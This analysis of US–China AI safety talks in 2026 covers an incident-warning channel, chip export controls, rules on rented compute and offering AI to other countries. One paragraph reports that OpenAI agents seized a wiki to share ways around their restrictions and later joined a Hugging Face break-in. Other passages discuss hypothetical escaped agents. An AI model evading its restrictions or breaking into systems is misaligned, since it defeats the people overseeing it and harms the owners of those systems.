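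Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is not clear whether the November round of the SI Dialogue took place. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *What Should the US–China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (2026) still described it as due that month. By December 5 there was no public report that it had happened, and neither government had published any triggers, operators or deadlines. Officials may be counting the Shenzhen summit as that round, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

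Abiri points out that a warning helps only after something has gone wrong, and wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That would bring the talks much closer to the safety standards Kelley and Drexel wanted. Comparing test methods, as Bessent suggested, would be a start, but it would give Kelley no yardstick unless the two governments also wrote down what they expected of developers.

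The choice of negotiators may cause trouble too. Elmgren and Koh suggested the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, with support from technical agencies. Bessent's Treasury has taken the lead instead, and the AI talks began inside negotiations over tariffs. This gives the talks the attention of powerful people but also exposes them to every trade dispute. The current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

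### Talks as part of the competition

Remler, who wrote the CNAS report on Chinese AI, regards the dialogue as part of the competition between the two countries. Much evidence supports this view. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American labs' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials have recommended the talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Because this reasoning is public, Chinese officials will presumably be careful about what they say.

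Beijing also stands to gain, since each meeting with the Americans supports its claim to be an equal in governing AI without requiring it to give up its efforts elsewhere. Two days after the September agreement, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should remain the main channel for AI governance and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

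Rivals can still run a useful hotline, as Washington and Moscow did after setting one up in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Scott Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argues that the two countries can cooperate on AI without trusting each other or agreeing about its risks, because a model that helped terrorists would be dangerous wherever it came from. This partly answers Drexel's worry about verification, since a government needs less proof of a promise that the other side has its own reasons to keep. The argument applies well to terrorists and thieves, whom both governments want to stop, but less well to an accident that would embarrass the government giving the warning.

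### Would Beijing give warning?

If Kelley and Drexel are right about how Chinese officials behave, the channel could fail because Beijing might never learn of an accident. A lab's managers might hide it from city officials, who might hide it from the central government. The channel also would not protect an engineer who wanted to speak up. Kelley noted that China had harassed and detained people who raised the alarm about earlier health crises.

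A channel similar to the proposed one already exists for disease. The International Health Regulations, which bind China, require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak could be an international emergency. Yet the organisation first learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a notice on the city health commission's website. The 24 hours begin only once national authorities have assessed the outbreak, so a local official can prevent the deadline from taking effect by not reporting the outbreak. An AI agreement with the same kind of deadline would have the same weakness.

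Supporters of a channel reply that practice and clear rules would make officials more willing to report. Steve Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. An official who has sent twenty routine notices takes less of a risk in sending another. And if the rules require officials to report an escaped model, an official would break them by staying silent.

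Beijing could also make labs report directly to the national regulator, bypassing local officials. This is more practical for AI than it was for blood collection, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and the regulator already deals with them. It would still work only if Beijing punished failing to report an incident more harshly than reporting one. Yuyuan Tantian's interest in penalties suggests that some people in China understand this, though it's unclear whether the penalties would fall on companies, officials or governments.

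American companies have reporting problems too. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, Khalid (2026) points out that the two most alarming incidents of the year had nothing to do with China. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German software wiki and posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways to get around their restrictions. Nearly 700 of the company's agents later took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Since OpenAI was slow to notice that escape, Washington could not have given Beijing a prompt warning either. Elmgren and Koh concede that neither country has good incident reporting at home, but they would start on the channel now because it will take time to set up and the risks are growing quickly.

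Once an escaped AI agent began attacking computers abroad, Beijing would have much less to gain from silence. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Chinese leaders would therefore have a strong reason to call Washington and explain that they had not ordered the agent's actions.

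American officials would more readily believe what Beijing told them if they had their own evidence, so the channel needs independent monitoring beside it. Monitoring would also let Washington call first. Chinese officials would find it hard to dismiss a question from an American official who could describe the agent and name the servers it came from. If Kelley and Drexel are right about local officials, Beijing might first learn of the accident from that call.

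## Restricting China's access to AI, and offering AI to other countries

Monitoring, contingency plans and incident warnings would mostly limit the damage from an accident. Kelley and Drexel also wanted to make accidents in China less likely by restricting the country's access to some technology. In Foreign Affairs, they called for restricting the commercial flow of "easily weaponized AI research". Drexel, but not Kelley, also backed limits on advanced chips, though he warned Joe Webster that "nothing's foolproof".

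### How the limits would work

The commercial flow of research is the transfer of knowledge through business. In a joint venture, engineers from an American and a Chinese company work on the same product, and the Chinese company learns how the technology works. An investor who buys part of a start-up may get a seat on its board or a look at its unpublished work. Kelley and Drexel don't say how the US government should close these routes, but it already has some of the powers it would need. A government committee reviews foreign investments in American companies and can recommend that the president block them. Export rules can also require a licence for sharing sensitive technical knowledge with foreigners.

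Restricting access to dangerous knowledge reduces the chances of an accident only if labs can't easily get that knowledge elsewhere. The drug researchers who used AI to design biochemical weapons described their experiment in a scientific journal, and limits on business deals would not affect such publications. China also does a great deal of AI research itself. By Kelley and Drexel's figures, it had nearly 30 percent of citations in AI journals in 2021, twice the American share.

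The word "weaponized" also suggests deliberate misuse more than accidents. The two overlap in biology, since a lab that can design a pathogen can also release one by mistake. But an AI agent that escaped during testing might come out of ordinary work on making agents better at programming. Research restrictions broad enough to cover that work would also hinder contact between Chinese scientists and their foreign colleagues, which seems to be how the Chinese scientists became concerned about AI safety. The limits would have to be narrow enough to leave that contact alone.

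Chips are easier to control than knowledge because they are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. Colin Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. A shortage of chips limits how many large models Chinese developers can train and how many copies they can run.

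Restricting chips does much less to stop Chinese developers from using a model that already exists, and Kelley and Drexel consider models easy to steal or copy. They add that tinkering can bring out dangerous abilities, for example by combining several models to plan and carry out chemical experiments. Developers also need fewer chips if they distill American models, and Asia Times (2026) reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies turned to distillation as Washington tightened the controls.

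### The controls as of December 2026

The US government banned exports of high-end chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to China in October 2022. It has since loosened and tightened the limits. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on the sale of AI chips around the world. Chinese companies may then have bought some of Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). A year later the Commerce Department said in guidance that such purchases had required a licence since 2023.

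In January 2026 the Commerce Department began allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes the H200 as worse than the best American chip but significantly better than anything China could get at home. If Drexel was right that chip limits reduce the danger, allowing these sales increases it.

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was remotely using around 2,300 advanced chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that rented chips could increase the computing power available to China by at least 60 percent in 2026. The Commerce Department had long held that it had no power to regulate cloud computing because cloud computing is not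 an export. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to give the department that power (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the bill has not become law.

On November 16, 2026, the department issued a rule that addresses the problem by regulating sales of the chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to a company that has its headquarters or parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on the government's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be well above it.

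Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify their end users, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Extra licensing requirements apply to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that they will be diverted. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China.

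The rule closes a large gap, but probably not completely. A Chinese company could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several data centres, though training one model across all of them would be slower. The rule also applies to data centres abroad, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips inside the United States. It does not address distillation, which requires access to a good model rather than to many chips.

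The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with Beijing, but it has kept them separate from chip controls. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were off the table at the September talks in New York, Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The November summit in Shenzhen produced no new agreement on advanced technology either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

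Beijing may not accept the separation. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rule. China could restrict exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium, or become less cooperative about AI incidents.

### Could the controls make Chinese labs less careful?

Kelley and Drexel think challengers take more risks than leaders. If so, export controls meant to keep China behind could lead to fewer dangerous projects there but make each one more dangerous. The 2023 texts don't discuss this.

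As an invented example, suppose Chinese labs run 100 risky projects, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, so that the average is one disaster. If controls reduce the number of projects to 60, but the labs hurry so much that the chance rises to 2 percent, the average becomes 1.2 disasters and the controls have made things worse. With 60 projects, the controls help only if the chance stays below about 1.67 percent.

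The same calculation can be applied to the new rule on rented chips. If renting raises China's computing power by 60 percent, cutting it off would reduce the total by three-eighths. If the number of risky projects fell by the same proportion, the rule would make disasters less likely unless the risk of each project rose by 60 percent or more. This is only a rough guide, because labs short of chips might drop their safest projects first, or run smaller versions of the same ones.

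The size of the disasters also matters. Controls on the best chips should affect the largest models most, and accidents with smaller models might do less harm. In the invented example, if each disaster did half as much damage, total damage would fall by 40 percent even though there were more disasters.

Drexel noticed the problem later. In *Catalyzing Crisis*, he and Withers wrote that countries take the greatest risks in a technology race when they think they are slightly behind, and that China's sense of being at a disadvantage could therefore make a catastrophe more likely. A country that is far behind may see little point in taking risks, while one that is a few months behind might catch up by skipping some tests. Chinese developers are roughly that close, so leaky controls may have left China at about the most dangerous distance.

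To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to know how many large models Chinese labs train and how carefully they test each one. They could judge care by the time between the end of training and release, and by the share of staff and computing power that goes to safety tests. They could compare companies that have plenty of chips with companies that don't, and compare the companies that bought H200 chips before and after the sales. If the buyers started testing for longer, this would suggest that scarcity had made them careless. If they trained more models and tested each one as briefly as before, it would suggest that the controls had been reducing the danger. The answer might not be clear, because Chinese safety rules were changing at the same time and companies publish little about their testing.

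The evidence so far fits either view. The collapse of safeguards in some Chinese reasoning models seems to have resulted from haste, but American developers also compete to release models quickly, and nobody has shown that a chip shortage caused it. Some of the ways Chinese companies have coped with the shortage have no obvious effect on safety. For example, Asia Times describes models that save computing power by activating only the parts needed for each question. But safety tests also use computing power, so a company that is short of it has a reason to cut them.

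A better argument for chip limits is that they give people more time to prepare, and it holds however careful Chinese labs are. If a dangerous capability reaches China six months later, software companies and hospitals have six more months to fix the weaknesses that an escaped agent could exploit. Even controls that are sometimes evaded can provide some of that time. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it, and the US government's own preparations for AI accidents have been slow.

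### Atoms for Peace as a model for AI

Restricting China's access to chips also doesn't stop other countries from using Chinese AI. In Politico Magazine, Kelley and Drexel argued that while Western governments were negotiating rules for AI, China was building AI systems with its allies and client states, and that these systems could pose risks worldwide. They wanted the United States to offer other countries a better alternative to Chinese AI.

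Kelley and Drexel suggested giving developing countries access to cloud computing for AI if they met safety standards. They modeled the idea on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, in which he proposed sharing the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology under international safeguards. For example, a university in Kenya could train a model for diagnosing crop diseases on American chips without having to buy any. In return, Kenya's government might require safety tests for AI in hospitals and power grids. Fewer countries would then depend on AI from Chinese labs, though this would not make the labs themselves safer.

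The nuclear precedent is mixed. Eisenhower's speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But sharing nuclear technology also helped some countries move towards a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water.

Giving a country access to cloud computing is safer in one respect than giving it a reactor, because the chips stay in the provider's data centre and the provider can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But the customer can keep any model it has already trained. Inspection would also be harder, because inspectors can weigh uranium but nobody has an equally good way to measure how dangerous a model is.

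Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, reject the comparison for another reason. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they point out that AI is a way of supporting decisions or automating tasks, not itself a weapon. They are writing about the arms race, but the point also applies here. Nuclear safeguards mainly aim to keep material out of bombs. A safety standard for AI would have to depend on its use, since software that advises farmers and an agent that runs a power grid can fail in completely different ways.

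Developing countries may also not want the conditions. Drexel later acknowledged that some fear strict safety rules would stop them from getting the full benefit of AI, and that China encourages this fear. They have alternatives, because many Chinese models are free to download, and China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026. The main advantage the United States has is its very large share of the world's computing power. Kelley and Drexel were right to base the offer on this, though the help would have to be generous and the conditions fairly light.

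The American AI Exports Program is the closest thing today to Kelley and Drexel's proposal to offer AI to other countries. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology to sell abroad. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) notes that these exports can include security standards as well as chips and infrastructure. But the programme mainly aims to spread American technology, whereas Kelley and Drexel wanted to use access to that technology to get other governments to adopt safety standards.

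The new chip rule complicates such offers, because Washington would presumably like to win over Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Cloud computing could help by letting customers use chips in American data centres, so that nobody would need to ship any to countries where they might go missing. Providers would still have to check that their customers were not renting on behalf of Chinese companies.

### Drexel's case for a larger American lead

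Drexel wrote about the competition with China again, without Kelley, in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (April 2025). The report covers military AI, the use of AI to strengthen state power, genetic engineering and catastrophic risks. Drexel expects little cooperation with Beijing on any of them. He rates the chance of cooperation highest for catastrophic risks, at "medium-low".

Drexel therefore wants the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority" by expanding its lead in computing power, data, talent and institutions. He argues that near-equality with an uncooperative China would lead both countries to lower their standards. He acknowledges that safety advocates fear such a race, but replies that it has already begun and that there is no better feasible alternative.

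Drexel also calls the American focus on catastrophic risks "counterproductive". When American leaders talk mainly about danger, China can offer a more hopeful picture of AI to other countries, which may then adopt Chinese systems and China's weaker safety culture. Drexel suggests that spreading American AI faster than China spreads its own might do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing.

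In 2023 Kelley and Drexel wanted the danger of a Chinese AI catastrophe "at the top of the agenda". Drexel still thinks that China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest source of risk, and still wants safety diplomacy to continue, only more quietly. Officials could follow both positions by treating accidents as a priority in private while talking about the benefits of AI in public. But the emphasis has changed a great deal. The first article presented the danger of accidents as a reason to worry about more than the race, while by 2025 Drexel was presenting it as a reason to win the race.

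The new position has two problems. A public that hears less about the risks will put less pressure on companies and officials to reduce them, and in 2023 Kelley and Drexel considered that pressure a major reason America was safer than China. A decisive lead may also be out of reach. Chinese developers have stayed close behind the Americans despite the chip controls, and Drexel notes that America's nuclear lead over the Soviet Union did not last long either. If Washington seeks a decisive lead but gets only a small one, China will still be close enough to gamble on catching up.

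### The charge that rivalry weakens safety

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and their allies use competition with China as an excuse to abandon safety methods that engineers developed for nuclear power and other dangerous technologies. They cite Kelley and Drexel's Politico Magazine article as an example, alongside pieces by or about Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

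Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism is mostly unfair to the Politico article. They are chiefly concerned with the military's use of AI, whereas Kelley and Drexel were writing about help for developing countries and proposed to make safety a condition of it. The criticism has some basis, since the article does use competition with China as a reason to spread American AI. It applies even less to the Foreign Affairs article, which called on American companies and the government to strengthen their safety work. It would apply much better to *Promethean Rivalry*, which came out the same month as the criticism and asks Washington to focus less on risks, though even there Drexel does not ask for lower safety standards.

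Khlaaf and Myers West's wider argument is a more serious problem for Kelley and Drexel, who expected China to be the reckless one. Khlaaf and Myers West describe the US as also being in a hurry. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". American companies have encouraged this attitude. The day after Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win "the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

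Khlaaf and Myers West think this haste could also weaken the United States against China, because unreliable AI in military systems and essential services would give an enemy more to attack. As an alternative, they point to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought experts should estimate the risks and a democratic society should decide how much risk to accept. In 1981, during the nuclear arms race, he proposed that a person's risk of death from nuclear power should be no more than about 1 in 10,000 a year. The United States has set no comparable limit for AI, but could do so without giving up its lead in chips.
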